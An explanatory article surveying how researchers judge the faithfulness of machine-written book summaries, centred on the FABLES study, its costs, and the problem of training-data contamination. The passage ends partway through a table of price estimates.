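# Judging machine-written book summaries with people who have read the books

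## Faithfulness, and why a summary of a whole book is hard to check

Book-length summarization means condensing an entire book, most often a novel, into a few hundred words. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this quickly and in clean prose, but checking the result is slow because only someone who knows the book can tell whether the summary matches it. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and partner institutions have worked on this problem since 2023, and in 2024 they took the unusual step of hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. In the central study, *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 14 such readers judged 3,158 statements from machine-written summaries of 26 books.

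### What faithfulness means

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source text, regardless of what is true in the outside world. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for human evaluation, adopts a working definition under which a statement is an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not state it, heavily imply it or logically entail it. An invented detail is therefore an error even if nothing in the book contradicts it.

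In an imaginary novel, the Titanic reaches New York safely, and a stewardess named Ines leaves the ship and spends the rest of the book searching for her sister. A model's summary of this novel contains the sentence "In April 1912 the Titanic hits an iceberg and sinks." The sentence is clear and historically true, and if it fits the sentences around it, nobody who reads only the summary will notice anything wrong. But it is unfaithful, because in the novel the ship arrives. If the summary also leaves out the search for the sister, it misses the main plot.

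The sentence is therefore factually true and coherent, but it fails on faithfulness and coverage. A summary is coherent if it is written in a sensible order without confusing gaps. Coverage is how well a summary includes what matters in the source and leaves out what does not. If the model had written "The Titanic docks in New York", the sentence would have been faithful but historically false.

Other researchers make similar distinctions under different names. *SummEval* (2020), a study of how to evaluate news summaries, and *OpeNLGauge* (2025), which describes an automatic evaluator, both use "consistency" for agreement with the source and "relevance" for the choice of important content. *OpeNLGauge* describes relevance as the more subjective of the two, since it can be unclear what belongs in a summary.

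Faithfulness is harder to judge when a summary adds a true detail that the source lacks. For example, the summary might say that the Titanic was built in Belfast when Belfast is not in the novel. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called such an addition an extrinsic hallucination, as opposed to an intrinsic one, which garbles material that is in the source. In their example, a summary of a news article about a candidate for mayor of London correctly dated the election to 2016, though the year was not in the article. They argued that such additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this.

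"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" suggests that the dispute over whether to tolerate true additions matters little in practice, because few additions are true. Annotators examined five summaries of each of 500 BBC articles and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, meaning claims the article doesn't support or contradict, were wrong. Those systems are several generations old, so the percentage shouldn't be applied to current ones. But the argument for tolerance is weaker for fiction anyway, since most of what a summary of a novel contains, such as who marries whom or who committed the murder, is true or false only within the book.

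A judge can assess a summary's coherence from the summary alone and can usually check its historical truth in an encyclopedia. Judging its faithfulness or coverage requires knowing the book.

### Judging claims instead of whole summaries

A summary of several hundred words is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, so researchers divide it into claims. A claim is a short statement, taken from a summary or written by a reader, that a person can judge on its own. It usually has to include context from the surrounding sentences. For example, a summary of the fantasy novel *Divine Rivals* collected by Kim and colleagues contains the words "She hasn't heard from him in months". The corresponding claim names both people, Iris Winnow and her brother Forest.

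With one verdict for each claim, the faithfulness score of a summary is a simple proportion:

faithfulness = number of claims judged faithful ÷ number of claims judged

A summary scores 0.9 if 18 of its 20 claims are faithful. To test whether judging in small pieces is worth the extra work, Krishna and colleagues compared ratings of whole summaries with clause-by-clause judgments of the same summaries. They used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, with three annotators for each summary. On a 100-point scale, annotators' scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 when they rated it whole and 7.8 when they judged its clauses. For the stories alone, the figure fell from 18.5 to 6.8.

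Annotators could judge a random half of the clauses and the summaries would still rank in nearly the same order as with the full set (a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). One weakness of the method is that it weights every clause equally, so getting a character's hair colour wrong lowers a summary's score as much as naming the wrong murderer.

### How long a novel is, for a model and for a person

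Models process text in tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. The 26 books in FABLES average 121,467 tokens, or roughly 94,000 words. The shortest has just under 50,000 tokens and the longest, Rebecca Yarros's *Fourth Wing*, has almost 244,000.

The obstacle for a model used to be its context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. In 2023 the standard version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had a window of about 8,000 tokens. An average novel was about fifteen times too long for it, so programmers had to feed the book in piece by piece. By mid-2024 most long-context models accepted between 128,000 and a million tokens, and most novels now fit. The UMass Amherst NLP (natural language processing) group, which has done much of the research on judging book summaries, writes of windows that grow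 to millions of tokens.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an average book takes at least 8 to 10 hours to read. That may be low, since the people OpenAI paid to read whole books for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) took over 12 hours on average. Even at 8 hours a book, one person would need more than 200 hours to read the 26 books in FABLES before giving any verdicts, and getting a second opinion on each book would double that.

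A checker also can't easily skip the reading and look things up. They could quickly check the sentence about the iceberg by searching for "Titanic". But to check a claim that Ines never forgives her sister, they would have to know the whole story, including the scenes where she might have forgiven her but didn't.

### How earlier studies avoided the reading

Most researchers avoided this problem by not asking people to judge long summaries. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from June 2018 to September 2022 on long-form summarization, meaning summaries of at least 150 words. Of these papers, 101 had no human evaluation, and in another 17, people judged only short summaries from other collections. In total, 73% of the papers had no human judgment of long summaries.

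Of the remaining 44 papers, only 12 reported how well their annotators agreed with one another, and two released the raw judgments. Twenty papers in the survey described human evaluation as expensive, difficult or slow, mainly because the texts were long. Yet the source documents averaged only about 1,300 to 7,600 words, depending on the collection. Even in the collection with the longest documents, the average was about a twelfth of the length of an average FABLES book.

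Automatic scores were a poor substitute. The most common, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Maynez and colleagues showed that this reveals little about faithfulness. One system's summary scored well even though it called the politician Zac Goldsmith "Zac Goldwin" and described him as a Labour candidate instead of a Conservative one.

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people about summaries of whole books, but only about their coherence. They bought 100 books from the previous year, averaging 190,000 tokens, and had GPT-4 summarize each one twice. One summary came from hierarchical merging, in which the model summarizes each chunk of the book and then merges neighbouring summaries until one is left. The other came from incremental updating, in which the model works through the chunks in order and revises a single summary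 as it goes.

Four experienced proofreaders, hired through the freelance site Upwork, then read the summaries without the books. They highlighted every passage that confused them and wrote down the question it raised. They spent about half an hour on each summary and earned $15 for it, so reviewing all 200 cost $3,000 and took 100 hours.

The proofreaders marked 1,193 problems, 840 in the incrementally updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Chang and colleagues sorted these into eight types. The most common was failing to explain a person, place or thing, as when a "mysterious man" appeared in a summary and the proofreader asked who he was. Missing events and motives were the next most common in the updated summaries. The other types were sudden jumps in the story, irrelevant details, repetitions, contradictions and faulty language.

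As a check, the same four people reviewed marks on books they had not handled themselves, and agreed in 79.7% of cases that the passage was confusing. This measures what share of the marks were justified. The researchers did not measure how many confusing passages the proofreaders missed.

Scoring coherence also proved easy to automate. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 definitions of the eight error types and worked examples, then had it check each summary sentence by sentence. Their score, BooookScore, is the percentage of sentences in which the model finds no error. Annotators accepted 78.2% of the model's marks, almost the same share as for the human ones. The overall scores were also close, with the model giving 82.4 and the proofreaders 82.1 for incremental updating, and 90.8 and 89.4 respectively for hierarchical merging. The researchers estimate that using the model for their further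 comparisons saved $15,000 and 500 hours of human work.

None of this required anyone to open a book, so it could not check the summaries against the books. Chang and colleagues left faithfulness out because the source texts were too long for any existing way of evaluating it, though they did notice unfaithful statements in passing from every system they tried. In a summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, Claude 2 gave a character named Hari the wrong mother. A proofreader who has only the summary would not notice this mistake. GPT-4 got Hari's parentage right in one place and wrong in another. An attentive proofreader could catch that contradiction but could not tell which version matched the novel.

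At $30 an hour, paying the proofreaders to spend 8 to 10 hours reading each book first would have cost $240 to $300 a book, or $24,000 to $30,000 for all 100, compared with $3,000 for the coherence study. This estimate is too low, because these books were about 50% longer than the average novel in the later studies.

BooookScore measures only coherence, which the UMass Amherst NLP group calls a major limitation. The group describes FABLES as its attempt to fill the gap. Kim and colleagues assumed that nobody can afford to have annotators read long books just to judge summaries. But many people read novels anyway, so the researchers looked for people who had recently finished one, asked which it was, and paid them only to judge the summaries.

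## Finding people who have read a book the model has not

Famous books are the easiest to find readers for. Many freelancers have read *Pride and Prejudice* and could judge a summary of it. But companies train language models on enormous collections of text that include the novel, along with study guides, essays and plot summaries about it. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes a test book or writing about it. A model can produce a decent summary of *Pride and Prejudice* partly from what other people have written about the novel, so a high score is poor evidence that the model could summarize an unfamiliar book.

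An obscure novel is unlikely to be in the model's training data, but few people will have read it, so researchers would have to pay people to read it before they could judge a summary of it.

Popular new novels meet both requirements for a while. A bestseller finds thousands of readers within weeks, while training data that ends before the publication date can contain little more than advance publicity for the book. Kim and colleagues relied on this when they built FABLES.

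### Starting from the readers

Kim and colleagues chose their readers before their books, though the usual approach would be the reverse. On Upwork, they looked for people who said they had read at least one English-language book from 2023 or 2024, and they chose 14, all native English speakers. They bought 26 of the titles these readers listed and converted the e-books to plain text so that models could summarize them and readers could search them while judging.

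This meant the researchers didn't have to look for someone who had read a particular book. It also made second opinions hard to get, because they would have had to find another freelancer who had read the same recent novel.

The researchers relied on people's own reports of what they had read. They asked readers to make sure they had read the entire book closely before starting, and told them they should not need to reread it to judge most claims.

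Karpinska and colleagues recruited readers in the same way for their study later in 2024. Some of these readers followed new fiction so keenly that they received advance copies and could work on novels not yet on sale, which are about as safe from contamination as commercial novels can be.

### Which books they had read

When readers supply the books, the selection reflects their taste. Of the 26 books in the list that Kim and colleagues published, 12 have a romance label, and 22 are labelled romance, fantasy, thriller or a mix of these. The list marks 24 of the authors as women. The genre labels are rough. For example, *She Is a Haunting* by Trang Thanh Tran is a romance in this list but horror in the one from Karpinska and colleagues.

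The authors' sex probably has little effect on whether a model gets the plot right, but genre could matter more. Romances and thrillers tend to have a definite outcome, so a reader can say with confidence whether the couple ended up together or who the killer was. The results may not carry over to experimental fiction, where readers might disagree about what happened. They also don't cover other languages, since all the books are in English, 17 of them in American English.

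The only nonfiction book is David Grann's *The Wager*, about an eighteenth-century shipwreck and mutiny. It came out in April 2023, but people had already been writing about the wreck for more than 250 years, so a model could know a good deal about the events without having read the book. It could also add a true detail that Grann leaves out, which would make the summary unfaithful, as the Belfast detail does in the Titanic example.

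Two of the novels are older than the study's description suggests. Elsie Silver's *Flawless* came out in June 2022, and Meg Mason's *Sorrow and Bliss* came out in September 2020, more than three years before the models summarized it in February 2024.

A 2023 publication date did not guarantee that a book was new to every model. Anthropic says the training data for Claude 3 Opus, one of the five models in the study, ends in August 2023, and 19 of the 26 books had come out by the end of that month. Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough check on whether this mattered. The training data for the version of GPT-4 Turbo in the study runs to December 2023, over two years later than for the version of GPT-4. If having the books in the training data had helped much, GPT-4 Turbo should have had an advantage, yet readers judged about 78% of the claims from each model faithful. This is weak evidence,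 though, because the two models also received the books in chunks of very different sizes.

### Why a closed-book test proves little

Researchers often look for contamination with a closed-book test, in which they ask a model about a book without giving it the text. If the model gets many more answers right than it would by guessing, it must have learned about the book in training. In a version of this test, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge claims without any text from the book, and it did very badly.

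That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the book was absent from the training data. Karpinska and colleagues compare the test to an exam that a student takes without the textbook, and they point out that imperfect memory can still be useful. A student who can't recite a chapter may still find the right page faster for having read it once. Similarly, a model might fail the test without the text but, when given the text, do better than it would on a truly new book.

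Changing the names in a famous book doesn't solve the problem either. ∞Bench, a set of tests on long texts, replaces important names in well-known novels. When Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered versions, it recognized the originals and identified the changes.

There is now direct evidence that a model can train on a book and show almost no trace of it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) examined four books that they knew were in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They went through each book in short overlapping windows, giving the model 50 tokens each time and calculating how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50.

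Some sentences are easy to predict even for a model that has never processed them. As a baseline for each book, the researchers ran the same calculation on a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. They counted a passage in the older book as memorized only if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the newer one. Before making the comparison, they removed old quotations from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, their comparison for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was probably in the model's training data.

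By this measure, the model had memorized over two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). For the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one window passed the threshold. Anyone who tested the model on *Killer Instinct* alone might have wrongly concluded that the book was new to it.

Even memorized text can be hard to get out of a model. The researchers estimated that up to 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word from the model. A closed-book test usually involves far fewer attempts.

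These figures are about exact wording, which a model doesn't need to write a summary. It could learn who marries whom in *Fourth Wing* from reviews and fan sites without memorizing a sentence of the novel. So even a perfect test for memorized text would miss some of the contamination that matters here.

### How long a new book stays new

Since no test can prove that a model hasn't seen a book, Karpinska and colleagues consider it safest to use novels that came out after the model's training data ends. But every new model has later training data, so researchers have to keep replacing the books. The newest of the 26 novels in FABLES came out in February 2024, so a model trained in 2026 could have learned from any of them, and from more than two years of reviews and discussion.

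The books with the most readers may be the first to end up in a model's training data. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested how much of 81 copyrighted books they could get three leading models to reproduce. They tended to recover more text from books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean that both rankings were identical). They also found 80 of the 81 books in at least one of two large pirated collections. This is awkward for studies like FABLES, which need books popular enough that they can find people who have read them.

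Still, models don't memorize every well-known book at length. In *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), most attempts to extract in-copyright books recovered 10% or less of the book. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, when asked only to continue the text, reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word.

None of these three studies measures how much models have memorized of the novels from 2023 onwards. Liu and colleagues tested only older books, as did Ahmed and colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues used recent books only as the comparison set of unseen books. It is probably safest to assume that current models know the popular FABLES novels to some extent, without estimating how much.

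Kim and colleagues could not release the novels because of copyright, but they published the summaries and claims with the readers' verdicts, reasons and supporting quotations. This lets other researchers check the work, but the verdicts can also end up in the training data of later models. To avoid this, Karpinska and colleagues published only a sample of their claims, about classic novels, and kept the rest private.

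All this limits what FABLES can still be used for. The readers' verdicts on the 2024 summaries are as reliable as before, because later models don't change what GPT-4 wrote in February 2024. But testing how well a current model summarizes an unfamiliar novel requires new books and new people who have read them.

### Other ways to find informed judges

Paying people to read is affordable if the texts are short. For SQuALITY (2022), Wang, Pang and colleagues hired writers to read short stories and summarize them from scratch. To get more out of each reading, they asked each writer for five summaries per story, one of the whole plot and four that answered specific questions. Several writers read each story, so they could also judge one another's summaries. The science fiction stories in the study by Krishna and colleagues came from SQuALITY.

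SQuALITY takes its stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. The stories are convenient because anyone can republish them, but Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, think models have probably memorized them. The researchers looked for stories that no model could have trained on, and went to the writers because they were the only people certain to know them.

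The researchers recruited writers through the mailing lists of creative writing programmes, posts on X and direct emails, and screened them by education or past work. Nine writers took part. Eight had a writing degree and seven had published before. Each could submit up to five stories that had never appeared online. Four writers sent five stories each and the other five sent one each, for a total of 25.

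The researchers also measured the stories' perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to a model, using the small model Llama 2 7B. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty, and higher values mean more uncertainty. The unpublished stories scored between 9.2 and 21.6, compared with 1.3 for the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in the model's training data. The researchers could not run this check on GPT-4 or Claude 2.1, but the stories' history makes it very unlikely that either model had been trained on them.

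Each writer then judged GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summaries of their own stories. The writers gave the top mark for faithfulness, meaning that everything was correct, to 44% of the GPT-4 summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. When asked the same question, Claude gave the top mark to 85% of the summaries, while the writers gave it to 27%.

Authors can catch mistakes that another reader might miss. One story ends on a mountain with the words "The cold settled into me". The writer meant that the narrator died, but a summary stated that the narrator had decided to stay at the summit. For all three models, the writers also gave lower average marks to summaries of the ten stories with unreliable narrators.

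But authors know what they meant as well as what they wrote, so they may mark a summary down for missing something the story itself failed to make clear. One of the writers was instead impressed that a summary contained analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done".

The main limitation is that the stories are short, averaging 4,327 tokens, about a twenty-eighth of the length of the average FABLES book. The method would work for unpublished novels too, but novelists might hesitate because the researchers have to send the text to AI companies. Subbiah and colleagues warned the writers about this and asked the companies not to train on the stories.

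In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) argue that newer models will inevitably become familiar with any recent novel, so they went back to well-known books and used new questions instead. They had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o invent prequels, which are short accounts of what a character did before the book begins. People who knew the book then decided whether each prequel was consistent with it.

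In one invented prequel, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, goes to India as a young man and becomes an expert on poisons by studying a medical text there. The annotators marked the prequel as a contradiction because Faria never shows this expertise in the novel, although no sentence explicitly rules it out. A judge has to know everything Faria does in the book to reach that verdict, and is unlikely to find the answer in an essay or a study guide.

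The four annotators were two graduate students of literature or a related field and two computer scientists. They worked only on books they had read several times and could recall in reasonable detail. Together they covered 13 books, eight in Chinese and five in English, and judged 795 prequels at about ten minutes each. They agreed fairly well, although some disagreements came from different views of a character.

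New questions prevent a model from repeating a memorized answer, but it can still draw on its memory of the book. PRELUDE's 2025 results suggest that this memory matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best score, 65.1 out of 100, with no text from the book. When Yu and colleagues gave it the 40 passages that seemed most relevant, its score fell to 60.7. People scored 81.7 on a subset of the questions. PRELUDE can therefore show how well a model reasons about a book it may already know, which is a different skill from summarizing one it has never processed.

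## How readers judged the claims, and what it cost

For every book in FABLES, five models each wrote a summary, GPT-4 broke the summaries into claims, and a reader who knew the book checked each claim. One of the books was *Divine Rivals*, a fantasy romance by Rebecca Ross in which rival journalists Iris Winnow and Roman Kitt fall in love while two gods wage war. The summary by Mixtral, a freely downloadable model from Mistral AI, included the claim that Roman "is being pressured by his father to join the family business".

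### From the novel to a summary

*Divine Rivals* has 137,616 tokens, and only one of the five models, Claude 3 Opus, had a context window large enough for the whole novel. Kim and colleagues therefore used hierarchical merging. A program split the novel into chunks, always at the end of a sentence. The model summarized each chunk, then merged the summaries two at a time until one was left. When merging, it also received earlier merged summaries so it could continue the story without reintroducing the characters.

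The models worked with chunks of very different sizes:

| Model | Largest chunk, in tokens | Chunks needed for *Divine Rivals* | Model fees for all 26 books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | about 68 | $2.80 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | about 68 | $3.40 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | about 68 | $169.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 2 | $47.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 1 | $64.60 |

Merging in pairs takes 68 summaries to 34, then to 17, 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1. Mixtral could therefore rewrite a detail from the opening chapters seven times after first summarizing it, and could drop or garble it in any of those rewrites, whereas Claude 3 Opus could work from the whole novel.

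Mixtral could take in about 32,000 tokens at once, but Kim and colleagues chose chunks of 2,048 to match the earlier coherence study, BooookScore. If readers found more mistakes in Mixtral's summaries than in Claude's, part of the difference may come from the chunk size.

The finished summaries averaged 594 tokens, or roughly 450 words. That is about one word for every 200 in the book.

### From the summary to claims

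Kim and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to list the claims in each summary. Each claim could be at most two sentences long and had to include the people involved and, if possible, when, where and why something happened.

GPT-4 produced 23 claims from the Mixtral summary. The sixth, "Roman Kitt is under pressure from his father to join the family business," is close to the summary's wording, with the full name added. But the original sentence also mentions that Roman and Iris share a complicated background, and no claim covers that, so the reader would not have caught a mistake in that part.

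The researchers checked how accurately and completely GPT-4 had extracted the claims. They looked for a random 100 claims in the summaries they came from and found all 100, with nothing added or distorted. Then they checked 20 summaries, with 371 sentences and 450 claims, for sentences that the claims didn't cover. GPT-4 had left out 3.8% of the sentences, or about 14. Twelve were generic, such as "The narrative unfolds with intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters", and two contained minor details. GPT-4 had also dropped a few clauses from sentences it otherwise covered, as it did with Roman's background, but the researchers judged that none of these mattered to the story.

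The extraction still produced some odd claims. In the Mixtral summary, a town prepares for battle against "an unknown enemy - Dacre, the god of the Underlings". The published list splits this into claim 16, which leaves the enemy unknown, and claim 17, which is only the phrase "Dacre, the god of the Underlings" and not a statement anyone can judge. The hyphen probably caused the split, since the instructions told GPT-4 to put a hyphen between claims.

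Claude 3 Opus failed to produce a final summary for two books, *The Guest* and *Same Time Next Year*. For *The Guest*, it had one summary of the novel and another that described only a table of contents or similar material, and its output was a note that the two did not belong to the same story. Either novel would have fitted easily into one of Claude's chunks, so the second chunk was probably a scrap left over after the last complete sentence. GPT-4 extracted claims from this output, and the reader who had to judge them commented that most were incomprehensible and had nothing to do with the book. Kim and colleagues left both books out when they calculated Claude's percentages, though the claims are still among the 3,158.

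### What the reader did

The reader of *Divine Rivals* worked in a web page with the claims on the left and the full text of the novel on the right, and could scroll through the novel or search it for a word. Clicking on a claim opened a small window for the verdict, the reason and a supporting quotation. Readers could save their work and come back to it, which they needed to do because one summary took around two hours. Each reader received all five summaries of their book in random order.

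Readers judged the list of claims without seeing the prose it came from, so a summary's style could not sway them. FABLES therefore measures the summaries' content but provides little evidence of how well they read.

There were four possible verdicts:

- *Faithful* meant that the claim accurately reflected the book.
- *Unfaithful* meant that it misrepresented the book.
- *Partial support* meant that the book backed up some of the claim. In the imaginary Titanic novel, this would fit a claim that Ines leaves the ship in New York and searches for her brother, when she is searching for her sister.
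- *Can't verify* meant that the reader could not decide from the book. A claim that the author based Ines on her own grandmother might fall under this heading.

The reader marked the claim about Roman's father as unfaithful, explaining that Roman is under no pressure and that his father "bribes people so he gets his dream job". The father does interfere in Roman's career, but to help him get the job he wants. As with the claim about Ines and her sister, someone who had not read the novel could not check this claim by looking up a single scene.

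Across all the summaries, readers marked 2,422 claims as faithful, 417 as partly supported, 248 as unfaithful and 71 as impossible to verify. The faithfulness score in FABLES gives no credit for partly supported claims, so a claim with one wrong detail lowers the score as much as a complete invention.

Readers were asked for reasons and quotations as well as verdicts. They supplied at least one quotation for 3,051 claims, averaging nearly 150 words, but wrote a reason for only 1,513, or just under half. A reason matters most when the reader rejects a claim, because faithful claims often need no explanation beyond the quoted passage.

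Readers sometimes found it harder to choose evidence for a verdict than to reach one. One wrote that they could tell straight away whether a claim about a book's themes was true, but had trouble choosing a quotation to prove it. Another said some claims were so general that "I could use 20 or 30 quotations". A third pointed out that the only accurate citation for claims about style or intent would be the whole book. Kim and colleagues therefore paid for some hours that readers spent documenting verdicts they had already reached. Collecting quotations slowed the work, but it allowed other people to check the verdicts.

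After the last claim, the reader had to comment on the list as a whole, including any important omissions, events in the wrong order, misplaced emphasis and factual errors. The comments averaged a little over 100 words. They were necessary because readers could not record what was missing by judging claims alone. In *Divine Rivals*, for example, Iris exchanges letters with a stranger called Carver, who turns out to be Roman. The Mixtral summary mentions the letters but not who wrote them. Even if every claim about the letters were faithful, the summary would still lack the central twist of the romance. A reader complained of this omission in a comment on one of the summaries.

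### What the readers earned

Kim and colleagues paid $200 for each book, and the work took about 11 hours on average. For 26 books that comes to $5,200 and some 286 hours. Dividing these totals gives the following averages:

- $40 per summary
- $1.65 per claim
- 5.4 minutes per claim, including the time spent on the closing comment
- $18 per hour

Hourly pay varied widely because the fee was fixed and the time readers took had a standard deviation of 6.3 hours. A reader who took one standard deviation longer than average, about 17 hours, earned less than $12 an hour, while one who was faster by the same amount earned about $43. The proofreaders in the BooookScore study, who didn't need to know the books, earned about $30 an hour.

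The $5,200 covers only the readers' pay. Generating all 130 summaries cost another $288 in model fees, and extracting the claims cost $8. The researchers also had to buy the e-books, recruit the readers and analyse the results, but give no figures for these.

Checking a summary cost much more than generating it. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* cost $40 to check and, if it was typical, about 13 cents to generate. GPT-4 was the most expensive of the five models, and its summaries cost an average of $6.50 each to generate.

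Each mistake also costs more to find as models improve, because readers have to check the faithful claims too. Readers marked 83 of Mixtral's claims as unfaithful, which cost about $12.50 each to find. In the 24 usable summaries from Claude 3 Opus, they found only about a dozen, at roughly $80 each. A study of an even more faithful model would need many more books to find enough mistakes to analyse.

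### What paid reading would have added

These prices don't include payment for reading the books, because Kim and colleagues considered paid reading infeasible. Their own figures can be used to test that judgment.

Karpinska and colleagues estimate that a book takes 8 to 10 hours to read. If readers were paid $18 an hour for reading as well as judging, the reading would cost $144 to $180 per book. With five summaries per book, this would add $29 to $36 to the cost of each summary, bringing the total to $69 to $76 per summary. The 26 books would have cost about $8,900 to $9,900 instead of $5,200. That is much more but still feasible, given that Karpinska and colleagues spent about $8,000 on model fees alone in their study a few months later.

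If each reader judges only one summary, the full $144 to $180 for reading the book raises the cost of that summary from $40 to between $184 and $220. For 130 summaries of 130 different books, the total would be about $24,000 to $29,000. If the readers were as slow as the ones OpenAI hired in 2021, who took over 12 hours a book, it would be at least $33,000.

Kim and colleagues saved money by finding people who had already read the books and having each of them judge five summaries of the same book. Using the same reader for five summaries cuts the cost of paid reading per summary by four fifths. It would also make adding a sixth model fairly cheap. If the same readers were willing to continue, its 26 summaries would cost another $1,040 in pay.

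Kim and colleagues put the price of a second reader at $200 to $250 a book, which would have added $5,200 to $6,500 for the whole collection. They hired second readers for only two books because people who had already read the same book were hard to find. Paying someone to read a book and then judge the claims would have cost more, about $344 to $380, but the researchers could then have had a second opinion on any book.

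### What people and models charged for other work

For NoCha, a study by Karpinska and colleagues, readers wrote pairs of true and false claims about novels they had read. The 1,001 pairs cost about $3,330 in total, or $1.66 per claim, almost the same as a verdict in FABLES. About $2,800 of this was for writing the pairs. Writers were paid $3 to $5 per pair, but five of the 23 were volunteers, so the average was below $3. Another $285 paid for second readers to label 152 claims, and $242 paid for people to note how much of a book someone would need to judge a pair.

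This total leaves out the researchers' own time. Two of them each spent about 160 hours correcting the claims and discussing them with the writers. At the writers' rate of $18 to $30 an hour, these 320 hours would have cost between $5,760 and $9,600, considerably more than all the paid work. Including them brings the cost to roughly $4.50 to $6.50 per claim. The true cost per claim for FABLES must also be higher than $1.65, although its readers had less to write and its researchers probably had less to correct.

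Models were not much cheaper than people in 2024, at least when they had to process a whole book. Kim and colleagues had two models judge 723 claims about seven of the shorter novels, giving them the full text and one claim at a time. Claude 3 Opus cost about $1,070, or $1.48 per claim, and GPT-4 Turbo cost about $720, or $1.00 per claim. Neither model reliably spotted unfaithful claims.

The price is high because the model has to process the book again for every claim, whereas a person can read it once and then judge a hundred claims. The seven novels average about 98,000 tokens, and each had about 103 claims, so the researchers paid for roughly 71 million tokens of fiction per model. If Kim and colleagues had used Claude 3 Opus for all 3,158 claims at the same price per token, it would have cost about $5,800, more than they paid the readers. They could have put all the claims about a book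 into one request and paid for the text once, but a model might judge less carefully when given a hundred claims at once.

Prices were already falling that year. Karpinska and colleagues report the cost of running several models on their claims, again with the whole book each time. GPT-4 Turbo cost $1,280 for the books that fitted into its context window. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was more accurate and cost $640 for the same books, or 52 cents per claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus but was less accurate.

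A search program can reduce the cost further by picking out the passages that share the most important words with the claim, so that the model processes only those. Karpinska and colleagues ran GPT-4o this way three times over all their claims, with between 5 and 50 passages per claim, for a total of $330, or between 5 and 6 cents per verdict. The method works less well for claims like the one about Roman's father, where the answer depends on the entire novel.

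Models can also write test claims, for much less money than people. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) used models to produce 19,000 true and false claims about old novels for about 5 cents each, or less than $1,000 in total. At NoCha's prices, people would have charged about $32,000 for the same number. The models worked from chapter outlines and a short summary instead of the full text. Claims written directly from the whole book cost 7 cents each.

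Pham and colleagues checked small samples by hand and found no errors in 83.3% of the claims written from outlines, compared with 26.9% of those written from the full text. Each error-free claim cost about 6 cents to produce from outlines and 26 cents from the full text.

The table compares these prices. They are for different kinds of work, so the cheapest is not necessarily a substitute for the others.

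| Work | Price per claim | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict from someone who had already read the book | $1.65 | Kim and colleagues |
| The same with paid reading, five summaries per book | $2.83 to $3.13 (estimate) | Kim and colleagues |
| The same with paid reading, one summary per book | $7.57 to $9.06 (estimate) | Kim and colleagues |
| Claim written by a reader, without the researchers' time | $1.66 | Karpinska and colleagues |
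| Claim written by a reader, with the researchers' time | about $4.50 to $6.50 (estimate) | Karpinska and colleagues |
| Verdict from Claude 3 Opus with the whole book | $1.48 | Kim and colleagues |
| Verdict from GPT-4 Turbo with the whole book | $1.00 | Kim and colleagues |
| Verdict from GPT-4o with the whole book | $0.52 | Karpinska and colleagues |
| Verdict from GPT-4o with selected passages | $0.05 to $0.06 | Karpinska and colleagues |
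| Claim written by a model from outlines | $0.05 | Pham and colleagues |

### Model prices in 2026

All the model prices in the table date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now far too high. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has been falling 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at different times, using five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. For instance, getting 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

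Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites an earlier estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. In other work it cites, on two sets of mathematics problems, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.2-fold on the other.

Two and a half years separate the FABLES experiments from the estimate by Roodman and Bye. Over that time, rates between 3.2-fold and 13-fold a year would have reduced the $1.48 for a verdict from Claude 3 Opus as follows:

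| Fall in price per year | Total fall over 2.5 years | Price of the same verdict |
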